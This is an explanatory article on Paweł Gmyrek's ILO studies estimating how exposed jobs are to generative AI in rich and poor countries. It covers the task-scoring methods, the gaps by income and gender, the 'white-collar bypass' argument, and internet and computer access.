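# Paweł Gmyrek on the Unequal Exposure of Rich and Poor Countries to Generative AI

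## How Gmyrek's studies score jobs for exposure to generative AI

Paweł Gmyrek is a senior researcher at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. Since 2023 Gmyrek has been first author of four studies that estimate how many of the world's jobs could be taken over or assisted by generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, speech or computer code on request. Most research of this kind describes jobs with O*NET, an American database of tasks, so anyone studying other countries has to assume that work there resembles work in the United States. Gmyrek and the co-authors instead start from an international classification so that they can compare rich and poor countries. They argue that poorer countries may feel the disruption sooner than the benefit, based on a series of estimates that begins with a score for each task in each job.

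The first study, *Generative AI and Jobs* by Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond, estimated exposure globally, for countries at every income level. The ILO, where all three work, published it in August 2023, and a journal version followed in 2025. In *Buffer or Bottleneck?*, Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta (2024) studied Latin America and the Caribbean, and whether exposed workers there had the digital tools to use AI. Hernan Winkler is an economist at the World Bank, and Santiago Garganta works at CEDLAS, a research centre at the National University of La Plata in Argentina. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) then rebuilt the scores with five researchers from NASK, a Polish state research institute, in a separate study with the same main title as the first, *Generative AI and Jobs*. In *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) applied the rebuilt scores to 135 countries and added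 survey data on internet access and on what workers do in their jobs. Mariana Viollaz is a consultant at the World Bank.

In these studies, exposure is the degree to which generative AI could technically perform an occupation's tasks, not a forecast of job losses. The title of the ILO's press release for the 2025 index, *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*, blurs this distinction, though the ILO explains further down that its figures reflect potential exposure. An occupation has automation potential if most of its tasks score high, so that AI could take over much of the job. It has augmentation potential if AI could do some of the tasks but a person is still needed for the rest. The studies take their list of occupations from ISCO-08, the 2008 version of the International Standard Classification of Occupations, which divides all work into ten major groups and, at its most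 detailed "4-digit" level, into 436 occupations. To compare countries, the studies use the World Bank's income groups: low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high.

### The 2023 method

The ILO's documentation of ISCO-08 lists between 4 and 14 tasks for nearly every occupation, 3,123 in all. Gmyrek and colleagues sent these tasks one at a time to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The prompt told it that it was a "skills and AI specialist", gave it the task and the occupation's code, and stated whether the job was in a high-income or a low-income country. GPT-4 had to return a score from 0 to 1 for potential automation, with a short justification. For primary school teachers, it gave preparing lesson plans 0.60, because it could draft a plan but a teacher understands what the pupils need, and keeping discipline 0.15.

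Clerical work was the most exposed. About 24 per cent of clerical tasks scored above 0.75, the highest band, and another 58 per cent scored between 0.5 and 0.75. No other major occupational group had more than 4 per cent of its tasks in the highest band.

To get from tasks to occupations, Gmyrek and colleagues took the plain average, with equal weight for every task. ISCO-08 does not record how much of the working day each task takes, and labour force surveys lack the detail to fill the gap. But an average of 0.5 could describe a job in which AI half-does everything, or one in which it does half the tasks and none of the others. So they also calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely the task scores spread around their average, and classified each occupation by the two numbers together:

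- automation potential, if the mean is above 0.6 and the mean minus the standard deviation is above 0.5;
- augmentation potential, if the mean is below 0.4 and the mean plus the standard deviation is above 0.5.

They called occupations between these two "the big unknown" because AI's effect on them could go either way. They counted occupations whose tasks all scored low as not affected.

Two invented occupations, each with four tasks, illustrate the rule. The first has task scores of 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.725 and a standard deviation of about 0.06. The mean minus the standard deviation is about 0.67, so the occupation has automation potential. The second has scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of about 0.27. The mean plus the standard deviation is about 0.62, so the occupation has augmentation potential.

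The second classification depends on a single task. If that task scored 0.4 instead of 0.8, the mean would fall to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.11, and the occupation would no longer count as exposed. Weighting all tasks equally also affects the result. If the worker spent 70% of the day on the task that scores 0.8 and 10% on each of the others, the time-weighted mean would be 0.62, far above the limit for augmentation.

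In 2023, Gmyrek and colleagues asked GPT-4 for separate scores for high-income and low-income countries. The two sets barely differed, so they used the high-income scores for the whole world. A bookkeeping clerk in Malawi therefore has the same score as one in Norway, and any gap between countries in the 2023 results comes entirely from how many people hold each job. The similarity between the two sets is weaker evidence of equal exposure than it seems, because GPT-4 read the same task descriptions both times, with one word of the prompt changed. This test could hardly detect differences in what people do under the same job title, which the 2026 study later examined with survey data.

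### The 2025 index

For the revision, Gmyrek and colleagues wanted human judgement in the scores and more detailed, more recent descriptions of work than ISCO-08 offers. They took the descriptions from Poland's national classification, which maps easily onto ISCO-08 and lists 29,753 tasks in 2,541 occupations, nearly ten times as many tasks as ISCO-08. They first had three language models score every task. The scores from Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 clustered at the low and high ends, and the three sets of scores differed enough that it was hard to say which model to follow.

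They then drew a representative sample of 2,861 tasks and surveyed 1,640 workers in Poland. Each worker rated 35 tasks from their own major occupational group on a scale from 0 to 100. After removing people who mostly answered "don't know", the researchers had 52,558 ratings. The survey added less workplace experience than one would expect from its size, since half the respondents had never used generative AI and, for 91.5 per cent of the tasks, the raters did not report doing anything similar in their own jobs.

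Experts from the ILO, NASK and the Polish labour ministry reviewed 608 of the tasks, and they often disagreed with the workers. The score for welding fell from 0.43 to 0.05, while the score for estimating a household budget rose from 0.37 to 0.64. The researchers then gave GPT-4o and Gemini the workers' and experts' scores, had each model propose a final score, and averaged the two proposals. The models extended these corrections to the other 2,253 tasks in the sample. Finally, GPT-4o rescored the ISCO-08 tasks, using sets of already scored tasks as examples, and the co-authors manually reviewed 364 tasks whose scores had changed a lot since 2023.

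The arbitrating models' scores had a correlation of 0.96, but close agreement was likely because both were given the same pair of human scores and mostly had to choose a point near or between them. The expert review is a better safeguard. The team chose reviewers who know labour markets over people who build AI, reasoning that technologists tend to overrate what technology can do at work. This choice may correct that bias but introduce some bias towards underrating the technology.

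The new index also replaced the old categories with four gradients of exposure.

| Gradient | Mean score | Further condition | Example (mean, standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 or more | mean minus standard deviation at least 0.5 | Data entry clerks (0.70, 0.03) |
| 3 | 0.5 to under 0.6 | none in practice | Translators and interpreters (0.59, 0.11) |
| 2 | 0.4 to under 0.5 | mean plus standard deviation at least 0.5 | Graphic and multimedia designers (0.49, 0.09) |
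| 1 | under 0.4 | mean plus standard deviation at least 0.5 | Cashiers and ticket clerks (0.39, 0.14) |

The categories "minimal exposure" and "not exposed" rank below the four gradients, and "not exposed" now includes primary school teachers. Gradients 4 and 1 keep the 2023 formulas for automation and augmentation, respectively, almost word for word, and the two invented occupations would fall into them. Gradients 2 and 3 split the range between them. In the 2026 study, Gmyrek and colleagues treat gradients 1 and 2 as leaning towards augmentation, which leaves 3 and 4 leaning towards automation.

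The gradients have exact cut-offs, but the scores are imprecise. Four of the thirteen occupations in gradient 4, including general office clerks, have a mean score that rounds to the threshold of 0.60. Translators miss the category by 0.01. For a single occupation, the score is therefore more informative than the gradient.

### Why 2023 and 2025 do not make a trend

In 2023, 2.3 per cent of the world's employment was in occupations with automation potential. In 2025, 3.3 per cent was in gradient 4. Between those years, the share in all the other exposed categories fell from 29.2 to 20.5 per cent. Too much else changed between the two studies to conclude from these figures that AI had become better at replacing people and worse at helping them.

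Some scores rose because the technology had improved. Scores for web developers and database specialists went up as models became able to handle images and sound and to carry out several steps on their own. Clerical scores fell because Gmyrek and colleagues decided that their earlier scores had been too high. In 2023, tasks such as taking meeting notes had reached 0.9 in some cases, but two years of experience with the tools showed how much human effort these tasks still needed.

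Task scores within each occupation are closer together in the 2025 index than in the 2023 one. Under the rule, the resulting smaller standard deviations can change an occupation's category even if its mean stays the same. A hypothetical occupation with a mean of 0.62 fails the test for automation with a standard deviation of 0.15 but passes with 0.08. Another with a mean of 0.36 counts as exposed with a standard deviation of 0.16 but not with 0.10. Smaller standard deviations alone can therefore move jobs into the top category and out of the bottom one, which is the pattern in the published shares.

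### How good are the scores?

In 2023 Gmyrek and colleagues tested GPT-4 by having it score five randomly chosen tasks 100 times each. Cutting and washing hair averaged 0.06 and checking payment records 0.73, and no task had a standard deviation above 0.05. This shows that the model's scores are consistent but not that they are correct, because a model that misunderstands a task will repeat the mistake. The later reversal on meeting notes suggests that consistent scores can still be too high. Five tasks out of 3,123 is also a small sample.

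GPT-4's scores also depend on how tasks are worded. When the researchers had it write its own list of ten tasks for each occupation, it tended to score those vaguer tasks higher than the ILO's more specific ones. In support of the scores, the researchers cite earlier American research in which GPT-4's scores came close to those of human AI experts. Their own check on some 7,500 job titles also gave results similar to the task-based averages, but it used the same model, so it is again a test of consistency.

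In the ILO's own *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), Rossana Merola and co-authors warn that models asked to rate AI may overestimate their own abilities, and that their answers reflect patterns in text rather than how production works. They add that ordinary workers often misjudge what the technology can do, out of fear or unfamiliarity. Merola and co-authors also compared published measures of exposure for the United States and found that they disagree on whether high-paid or low-paid jobs are more exposed. The 2023 scores have a correlation of 0.28 with wages, whereas a well-known pre-ChatGPT measure by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne has a correlation of −0.56. Much of that gap arises because the measures cover different technologies, but it is still a good reason not to rely on a single index.

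Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond call their 2023 result an upper bound for three reasons. GPT-4's scores probably reflected the optimism of earlier writing about automation, including predictions that machines would soon sew garments. People still do that work because soft fabric is hard for machines to handle. The prompt covered only technical feasibility and left out electricity, internet access, digital skills and the price of software relative to wages. The researchers also used the high-income scores for all countries, although poorer countries face more obstacles to using AI. The 2025 study similarly describes its shares as the most that AI could affect if employers used it everywhere it can work.

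These are good reasons to expect actual use to fall short of potential, especially in poor countries, but they do not limit the potential itself, which rises as the technology improves. Gmyrek and colleagues acknowledge this when they call their estimates a "static snapshot" of exposure at the start of 2025. AI has improved a lot since then, particularly at doing long tasks on a computer without help, and several occupations were already close to the threshold for a higher gradient. Software developers had a mean score of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so a rise of 0.07 in each of their task scores would move them from gradient 3 to gradient 4. For computer-based work in well-connected countries, the 2025 figures are now more likely to be too low than too high.

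The ILO does not appear to have rescored the tasks since the 2025 working paper. The 2026 study, published in March, uses the 2025 index unchanged. Gmyrek cites the 2025 working paper as the source for *Occupational exposure to Generative AI*, an online chart of the scores. The ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026), a July brief on Southeast Asia, gives new employment figures, with 22.9 per cent of workers in exposed occupations and 3.3 per cent in the most exposed, but these do not require new scores. The country comparisons in the 2026 study therefore reflect what generative AI could do at the beginning of 2025.

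## Why richer countries have more exposed jobs

To calculate a country's exposure from occupation scores, Gmyrek and colleagues label each occupation by its exposure, look up its share of the country's employment in a labour force survey, and add up the shares of all occupations with the same label. Since the labels are the same in every country, national figures differ only because of occupational structure, the share of workers in each occupation.

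Two invented countries with 100 workers each show how this works. In both, office clerks have automation potential, shop assistants and drivers have augmentation potential, and farmers and builders are not exposed. The poorer country has 1 clerk, 11 shop assistants and drivers, and 88 farmers and builders. The richer one has 8 clerks, 13 shop assistants and drivers, and 79 farmers and builders. Jobs with automation potential therefore make up 1 per cent of employment in the poorer country and 8 per cent in the richer one, while jobs with augmentation potential make up 11 and 13 per cent. The automation gap arises only because the richer country has more clerks.

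### Filling in the missing countries

The calculation needs surveys that distinguish all 436 occupations, but many countries' surveys record only broader groups. For the 2023 study, Gmyrek and colleagues had full detail for 59 countries, including eight low-income and eight high-income ones. They estimated the others using broader ISCO-08 groups, which have shorter codes. Data were available for 97 countries at the 3-digit level, 122 at the 2-digit level and 141 at the 1-digit level.

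At each step they used the countries with more detailed data to calculate what fraction of each broad group had automation or augmentation potential. They averaged these fractions within each income group, giving more weight to countries with more workers, and applied the averages to countries that reported only the broad group. Suppose 5 per cent of a country's workers are in some group of clerks. If 60 per cent of that group has automation potential in the more detailed data from countries at the same income level, the group adds 3 percentage points to the country's estimate. They used the same approach for the last 48 countries, bringing the total to 189.

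In 2026, Gmyrek and colleagues instead matched each country that lacked detailed data to one of 50 "donor" countries with individual survey data, and used the donor's exposure values. They used an algorithm to find the closest match in broad occupational mix, internet use, region, GDP per capita and population. The resulting sample covers 135 countries and 67 per cent of the world's employment. It covers only 31 per cent of employment in upper-middle-income countries, mainly because China is missing.

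Both methods borrow detail from countries with similar incomes, so they build some of the relationship between income and exposure into the estimates. Matching by income makes sense because the jobs within a broad category differ between rich and poor countries. Demombynes, Langbein and Weber (2025), in *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, found that 47 per cent of agricultural workers in the United States are production managers, whereas the largest group in low-income countries is subsistence farmers. Using American detail for Malawi would therefore count many of its farmers as managers. The broad occupational mix, which accounts for much of the gap in exposure between rich and poor countries, comes from real data for most countries.

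The smaller differences are less certain. The ranking of income groups by augmentation potential changed when Gmyrek and colleagues expanded their analysis from 59 countries to 189 in 2023.

### A large gap in automation and a small one in augmentation

The table gives the percentage of employment in each category, with a dash where the studies give no single figure.

| Estimate | Low income | Lower-middle | Upper-middle | High income |
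|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, automation potential | 0.4 | – | – | 5.5 |
| 2023, augmentation potential | 10.4 | – | 13.5 | 13.4 |
| 2025, all four gradients | 11 | 20 | 25 | 34 |
| 2026, all four gradients | about 15 | – | – | about 32 |

In 2023, the share of jobs with automation potential was almost 14 times as large in high-income countries as in low-income ones, while the share with augmentation potential was less than a third larger. In percentage points, the two gaps are closer in size, at 5.1 for automation and 3.0 for augmentation, because few jobs in any country have automation potential.

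These two categories exclude the occupations between them, called "the big unknown", which made up 16.2 per cent of employment worldwide, or 553 million workers. That is more than the jobs with automation potential and those with augmentation potential combined. The 2023 comparison therefore does not show what happens to the largest exposed group.

The 2026 study has no such group, and its results are similar. Across the countries it covers, about 17 per cent of employment is in gradients 1 and 2, which lean towards augmentation, and about 8 per cent in gradients 3 and 4, which lean towards automation. In a smaller sample of 49 countries, gradients 3 and 4 held less than 3 per cent of workers in low-income countries, but 11 per cent of men and 17 per cent of women in high-income ones. Jobs leaning towards automation therefore appear to account for well over half of the gap between the totals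 of 15 and 32 per cent.

Augmentation potential varies less across countries because many occupations in this category are common everywhere. Shop sales assistants make up 6.7 per cent of employment in Poland and 5.1 per cent in Guinea-Bissau, and drivers of cars, taxis and vans make up 1.6 and 1.4 per cent respectively. In rich countries, managers and technicians add to the total. In low-income countries, retail and wholesale trade has more exposed workers than any other sector. Farming employs a large share of workers there but has almost no exposure.

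The size of the overall gap is uncertain. The difference between high-income and low-income countries is 23 percentage points in one of the 2025 and 2026 studies and about 17 in the other. Both use identical scores, so the discrepancy must come from which countries they include, how they fill in missing data and how they average the results. A March 2026 ILO press release on women's work gives 41 per cent for high-income countries, without explaining why this is higher than the 34 per cent of the year before. All of these figures show higher exposure in richer countries, but whether rich countries are "three times as exposed" depends on which figure is used.

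Exposure also varies widely within a single region. In its July 2026 figures for Southeast Asia, the ILO put the exposed share of employment at 42.2 per cent in Singapore, 28.1 per cent in the Philippines and between 20 and 22 per cent in Indonesia, Thailand and Viet Nam. Singapore also had the largest share in gradient 4, at 6.3 per cent, while Timor-Leste had the smallest, at 0.3 per cent.

### Clerks, women and graduates

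Clerical work explains most of the automation gap. It was by far the most exposed kind of work in 2023, and richer countries have more of it. The 2025 index added some professional occupations, such as software developers and financial advisers, to the upper gradients. These occupations are also more common in rich countries.

Women hold a large share of clerical jobs, so exposure differs between women and men as well as between countries. The next table shows the percentages of employed women and men who work in the categories closest to automation.

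| Estimate | Income group | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, automation potential | Upper-middle | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 2023, automation potential | High | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| 2025, gradient 4 | High | 9.6 | 3.5 |
| 2026, gradients 3 and 4 | Low | under 3 | under 3 |
| 2026, gradients 3 and 4 | Upper-middle | 10 | 6 |
| 2026, gradients 3 and 4 | High | 17 | 11 |

In low-income countries, few people of either sex work in offices, so women's and men's exposure can differ only a little. The gap widens as clerical employment grows. The ratio of women to men is lower in the 2026 rows than in the others, probably because gradient 3 includes software development and other fields with many men.

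Gmyrek and colleagues compared men and women in a regression on 1.38 million workers that controlled for age, schooling, sector and urban or rural residence. Women still had about 2.4 times men's odds of being in a job with automation potential rather than one with little or no exposure. For augmentation potential, the ratio was only about 1.2.

The gap between countries is much smaller among people with similar education. In low-income countries 32.5 per cent of college graduates are in exposed jobs, compared with 37.7 per cent in high-income countries. Graduates tend to enter similar occupations wherever they live, but poor countries have far fewer graduates. Demombynes and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different index, on which about 80 per cent of the best-educated workers in low-income countries had higher exposure, compared with 90 per cent in high-income countries.

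A low national average can hide a highly exposed minority, and in poor countries many of the few exposed jobs are among the best available. Less than 3 per cent of all workers in low-income countries are in gradients 3 and 4, but 13.2 per cent of college graduates are. In Senegal, 30 per cent of workers in the richest fifth of households have exposed jobs, compared with 6 per cent in the poorest fifth. The gap is smaller in Chile, which is much richer.

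### The white-collar bypass

In 2023, Gmyrek and colleagues compared the mix of occupations in countries at different income levels. Richer countries had a smaller share of elementary occupations, such as labouring and cleaning, and larger shares of managers, professionals, technicians and clerks. If poor countries would normally add clerical jobs as they grow, and AI can do much of that work, some of those jobs may never be created. This effect could be larger than the effect on existing jobs, and counting only existing jobs would miss it.

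In their 2026 study, Gmyrek and colleagues call this risk the "white-collar bypass" and liken it to premature deindustrialisation, in which developing countries start to lose manufacturing jobs before they become rich. They are most concerned about women and young people. In today's rich countries, office work brought many women into employment and gave young people a first job from which they could move up. A country that skipped this stage might still grow, but these groups would lose one of the usual ways they benefit from growth.

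If a low-income country acquired the occupational structure of a high-income one, its share of jobs with automation potential would rise from 0.4 to 5.5 per cent, based on the 2023 figures. If AI did the additional work instead, roughly 5 jobs in every 100 would be missing, and about 7 in every 100 among women's jobs. Counting all jobs in gradients 3 and 4 of the 2026 study would raise the overall figure to more than 10 in every 100. That would be a serious loss, but most of the jobs that a growing country adds would still be in other occupations.

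One weakness of the argument is that it compares different countries at about the same time and treats the richer ones as the future of the poorer ones. Today's rich countries built up much of their clerical workforce when records were on paper. A country that sets up its tax office or its banks now can use ordinary software from the start, and might need fewer clerks even if generative AI did not exist. To separate the effect of ordinary software from that of generative AI, researchers would have to follow clerical hiring within countries over time and compare places or firms that adopt AI early with those that adopt it late.

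The estimates also leave out occupations that do not exist yet, so they cannot show whether new jobs will make up for those lost. Gmyrek and colleagues acknowledge this and cite research by David Autor and co-authors, who estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs that did not exist in the 1940s. Gmyrek and colleagues also give the example of M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service that let many people bypass bank branches but created a network of 110,000 agents, 40 times the number of bank cash machines. AI may not create as many new jobs as it prevents, however, and an AI service may not need people in the way that M-Pesa needed agents to handle cash.

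Evidence on employment is still limited and mixed. The 2026 study cites Betai and Chen (2025), who examined a large online marketplace where clients are mostly in rich countries and many freelancers are in developing ones. After ChatGPT's launch, the number of outsourced service positions fell by an average of 39 per cent and the value of contracts by 48 per cent. Developing countries already exported this work, so the decline supports the idea that AI can close off white-collar opportunities, but it does not show what will happen to domestic office jobs.

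In Southeast Asia, by contrast, the ILO found that employment in highly exposed occupations was still growing in 2026, with no sign of large-scale job losses. Growth was weaker for young workers in some of these occupations. A bypass would probably appear first among young workers, since an employer can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone. But slower hiring of young people can have many other causes.

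### What other researchers find

Demombynes and colleagues at the World Bank provide the closest independent comparison. They used surveys of about 3 million workers in 25 countries and an older index by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans. The index links AI applications to the abilities that O*NET lists for each American occupation. On their scale from 0 to 100, dancers score 0, bus drivers about 50 and financial managers 100. The average worker scored 37 in low-income countries, 44 in lower-middle-income countries, 49 in upper-middle-income countries and 62 in the United States.

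These averages are positions on a relative scale, so the American figure does not mean that 62 per cent of workers are exposed, although the paper's conclusion describes it that way. The share of workers in the highest of four exposure bands was 12 per cent in low-income countries and 15 per cent in lower-middle-income ones. The sample includes only four low-income and two high-income countries, too few to show much about how scores vary within those groups. Scores can differ widely within an income group, as they do between Tanzania (39) and Mongolia (54), both lower-middle-income countries.

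In a widely quoted 2024 study for the International Monetary Fund, Cazzaniga and colleagues also built on Felten's index. They estimated that 60 per cent of jobs are exposed in advanced economies, 40 per cent in emerging markets and 26 per cent in low-income countries. The ranking is the same as Gmyrek's, but the levels are far higher because the index covers AI in general and uses a different threshold for counting a job as exposed.

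There is less agreement on whether the gap is mainly one of automation. Pizzinelli and colleagues, whose method the IMF study used, added a measure of how likely AI is to complement workers, based on each occupation's social, ethical and physical setting and the skill it requires. When they applied it to the United Kingdom, the United States and four middle-income countries, the differences between countries shrank. This suggests that much of the extra exposure in richer countries is in jobs where AI would help the worker, which is hard to reconcile with Gmyrek's result. The two methods distinguish automation from augmentation differently. Gmyrek and colleagues infer augmentation from how much task scores vary within an occupation, so a professional job whose tasks all score fairly high is rated closer to automation, even if law or custom would keep a person in charge. The small augmentation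 gap is therefore partly due to the scoring rule.

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, dropped the assumption that a task is equally exposed everywhere. They had a language model classify 18,797 O*NET tasks separately for each of 124 countries, given local conditions. The share of exposed tasks ranged from 3.3 per cent in South Sudan to 61.6 per cent in China. The share generally rose with income, but China is an upper-middle-income country, and it is missing from Gmyrek's 2026 sample. The *Atlas* covers robots and conventional software as well as AI, which helps explain why China, a major manufacturer, ranks first.

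Garg and colleagues agree with Gmyrek that clerical work is exposed even in poor countries and that women are more likely to work in occupations where technology can replace labour. They disagree with him about how far it replaces workers rather than assists them. In every country, they found more tasks open only to substitution than only to augmentation, and in most low-income countries the exposed tasks leaned heavily towards substitution. But roughly half of exposed tasks were open to either, and Garg and colleagues classify tasks, whereas Gmyrek and colleagues classify whole occupations. A job can contain several replaceable tasks and still need a person, so the two results are compatible to some degree.

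Gmyrek and a World Bank team draw opposite conclusions about timing from a similar relationship between income and exposure. In *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, Demombynes, Langbein and Weber of the World Bank expect disruption to come more slowly in many of these countries, which would give their governments time to prepare. Gmyrek and colleagues expect disruption to arrive before the benefits, because they think the few workers in automatable jobs are already online while many of those AI could help are not.

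## How gaps in internet and computer access separate risk from benefit

A worker usually needs a device and an internet connection to get help from AI, and many workers in poorer countries lack one or both. Gmyrek and colleagues base their argument about timing on this gap. If AI reaches clerks, who tend to be online, years before shop assistants, who often are not, a poor country could lose office jobs before its other workers become more productive.

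Gmyrek and colleagues developed this argument over three studies. In 2023, they noted poor access to electricity and the internet as a caveat to their global estimates. In 2024, they measured the gap in access in Latin America and asked whether it was a "buffer" that protects jobs from automation or a "bottleneck" that keeps workers from the benefits. By 2026, they had extended the analysis to other regions and summed up the position of poorer countries as "no buffer, big bottlenecks".

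### Computers at work in Latin America

In the 2024 study, between 2 and 5 per cent of employment had automation potential, depending on the country. The share with augmentation potential was 8 to 12 per cent in the paper's introduction, but up to 14 per cent in its detailed results. Total exposure, which includes "the big unknown", was 30 to 40 per cent in the introduction, but 26 to 38 per cent in the ILO's press release, *Generative AI could transform millions of jobs in Latin America*. The press release is closer to the country results, which range from 26 or 27 per cent in Barbados, Ecuador and Bolivia to 38 per cent in Costa Rica. The introduction's range of 30 to 40 per cent seems to be rounded.

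To estimate how many of these workers could use AI, Gmyrek and colleagues started with PIAAC, a survey of adult skills run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. PIAAC asks people whether they use a computer at work, but the data covered only four Latin American countries. The researchers therefore fitted a model to data from 112,112 PIAAC respondents around the world. It predicts computer use at work from a person's occupation, age, sex and education and from their country's income, internet use and broadband subscriptions. They applied the model to household surveys from 16 Latin American countries.

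The last step multiplies the share of workers whose jobs have augmentation potential by their modelled probability of using a computer at work. If these figures are 23 per cent and 70 per cent for a group of workers, then 16.1 per cent of the group could benefit from AI, and 6.9 per cent have a suitable job but no computer.

Across the 16 countries, 44 per cent of women's jobs with augmentation potential and 50 per cent of men's, about 17 million jobs in total, were done without a computer. The four countries with their own PIAAC data, which needed no imputation, show the same problem. In Mexico and Peru, just over 5 per cent of workers had a job with augmentation potential and a computer, and more than 8 per cent had such a job without one. In New Zealand the shares were 11.8 and 2.3 per cent. Poor workers had even less access. In Brazil, according to the ILO, only 40 per cent of the workers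 in poverty whose jobs AI could assist used digital technology at work.

Most workers in jobs with automation potential used a computer, except in Nicaragua, Guatemala and Honduras, where about half did not. Gmyrek and colleagues suggested that a lack of technology might give these workers a temporary buffer, and that the same was probably true in poor countries outside the region. This is hard to reconcile with the 2026 claim of "no buffer".

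"The big unknown" could prove more important than either category. It covered 14 to 21 per cent of employment. As AI improves, some of these jobs could move towards automation, and a lack of equipment would do little to slow that because most of these workers already had a computer.

The data are old. The PIAAC interviews took place in the 2010s, and the household surveys for Guatemala and Nicaragua date from 2014. In Peru, the share of people online rose from 40 to 74 per cent between 2015 and 2022. Much of that growth may have been on phones, so it does not necessarily mean that more people have a computer at work. Even so, "nearly half" is probably too high today.

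### Internet access in 49 countries

In their 2026 study, Gmyrek and colleagues switched from measuring access to computers at work to measuring internet access. They had survey answers on internet access for 31 of the 49 countries in this part of the study. For the other 18, they used a logistic regression to estimate each person's probability of having access. Its inputs included sex, age, education, occupation and sector, along with national figures for internet use, electricity, mobile subscriptions, urbanisation and income. To test the model, they counted everyone with a probability above 66 per cent as online and compared the results with the survey answers. The model was right 83 per cent of the time.

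The 49 countries have 441.8 million jobs in gradients 1 and 2, the levels that lean towards augmentation. Workers in 66.9 million of these jobs (15.1 per cent) have no internet access.

Countries vary widely around the average. In Switzerland and Singapore about a third of workers have exposed jobs, and all of them are online. In Mali 12 per cent of workers have exposed jobs and only a tenth of those are online, so 1.2 per cent of the workforce is both exposed and connected. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland are online, compared with 4.3 per cent in Guinea-Bissau, where the figure for drivers of cars, taxis and vans is 7.8 per cent.

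The few people in low-income countries whose jobs lean towards automation are much better connected, and 72 per cent of the college graduates among them are online. But in finance and business services, one of the most exposed sectors, nearly a third of workers in low-income countries have no connection. The introduction to the 2026 paper refers to a "small buffer" and the conclusion to "no buffer". The numbers fit the introduction better.

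The two studies do not show that the share of workers held back has fallen from half to 15 per cent.

| | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 16 in Latin America | 49, rich and poor |
| Type of access | Computer at work | Internet, mostly at home or for private use |
| Jobs counted | Augmentation potential, 2023 scores | Gradients 1 and 2, 2025 scores |
| Share without access | Nearly half (17 million) | 15.1 per cent (66.9 million) |

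A shop assistant with a smartphone but no computer at work counts as held back in the first study and as connected in the second. The second study also includes rich countries, where almost everyone is online.

The 2026 figures are incomplete. The 49 countries account for 43 per cent of world employment, but only 7.5 per cent of employment in East Asia and the Pacific, because China is missing. Coverage of low-income countries is about a third, and Gmyrek and colleagues think the true gap there is probably larger than in their data. The 18 countries without survey answers include India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Ethiopia, so a good part of the 66.9 million is a prediction. The 83 per cent success rate is a limited guide to accuracy in those countries, since the test used countries with data, and many of these are rich places where "online" is nearly always the right guess. A World Bank reviewer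 reran the code in January 2026 and reproduced every exhibit in the paper by Gmyrek and colleagues, which rules out some kinds of error but does not test the predictions.

### Whose access matters?

More fundamentally, benefit and harm depend on different people's access. A shop assistant who wants AI to draft messages to customers needs an internet connection. But an employer can automate a clerk's work even if the clerk has no internet at home, and a clerk with a good smartphone may be quite safe in an office that keeps its records on paper. Computer use at work is therefore more relevant to the risk of automation, and by that measure the poorest countries in the 2024 study did have a buffer.

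According to the 2024 study, a basic AI licence cost 20 to 30 US dollars per user per month, which is a lot for a small firm in a poor country. Low wages also reduce what an employer saves by replacing a clerk. Both the licence price and low wages should slow automation in poor countries, even in offices that are fully online.

The access figures may understate how much poor countries could benefit from AI. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August, describes AI tools that work over an ordinary voice call or text message, or offline on a phone. One of them, Nuru, recognises crop disease from a photograph of a leaf, and did so more accurately than agricultural advisers. It helps farmers, who have almost no exposure in Gmyrek's index. A poor country could therefore gain from AI even in jobs with little exposure in the index, although Nuru is a small image-recognition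 model and not generative AI.

### Access is not use

Even among people who are already online, AI use varies widely with national income. The World Bank reports that by April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. These figures come from web traffic, which undercounts China and can count one person with several devices more than once. Even so, an internet user in a high-income country was about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, a difference that missing connections cannot explain.

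Newer figures for firms show a smaller gap. In 2026 the World Bank surveyed firms in the United States and six developing countries (India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand). The table gives the percentage of firms using each kind of AI, with the developing countries averaged. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

| Use of AI | Size of firm | United States | Six developing countries |
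|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 5–19 workers | 24 | 17 |
| Chatbots | 20 or more workers | 51 | 27 |
| Agents or automated processes | 5–19 workers | 14 | 8 |
| Agents or automated processes | 20 or more workers | 42 | 14 |

In Nigeria, 21 per cent of firms that keep their records mainly by hand had adopted some form of AI, usually a chatbot on a phone. The 2024 study would have counted most workers in such firms as unable to benefit. The gap is widest for AI agents in larger firms, the kind of AI most likely to replace office staff. So far, firms in these countries have adopted AI that assists workers faster than AI that automates their work, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument about disruption.

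The survey is not conclusive, because none of its six countries is low-income and it left out informal firms and those with fewer than five workers. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 per cent of people work in businesses with fewer than ten workers, and more than half work for themselves.

### When the customer is abroad

A worker in a poor country can also lose a job to AI that somebody in a rich country has adopted. The clearest evidence is Betai and Chen's study of an online marketplace, where outsourced positions fell by 39 per cent on average after ChatGPT's launch, most steeply for skills that AI can more easily automate. Some freelancers moved on to more complex and better-paid work, but Gmyrek and colleagues describe them as a relatively small group. The World Bank cites the same 39 per cent as a fall "in 2025", which suggests a single year's drop, while Gmyrek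 and colleagues describe it as the average change since the launch.

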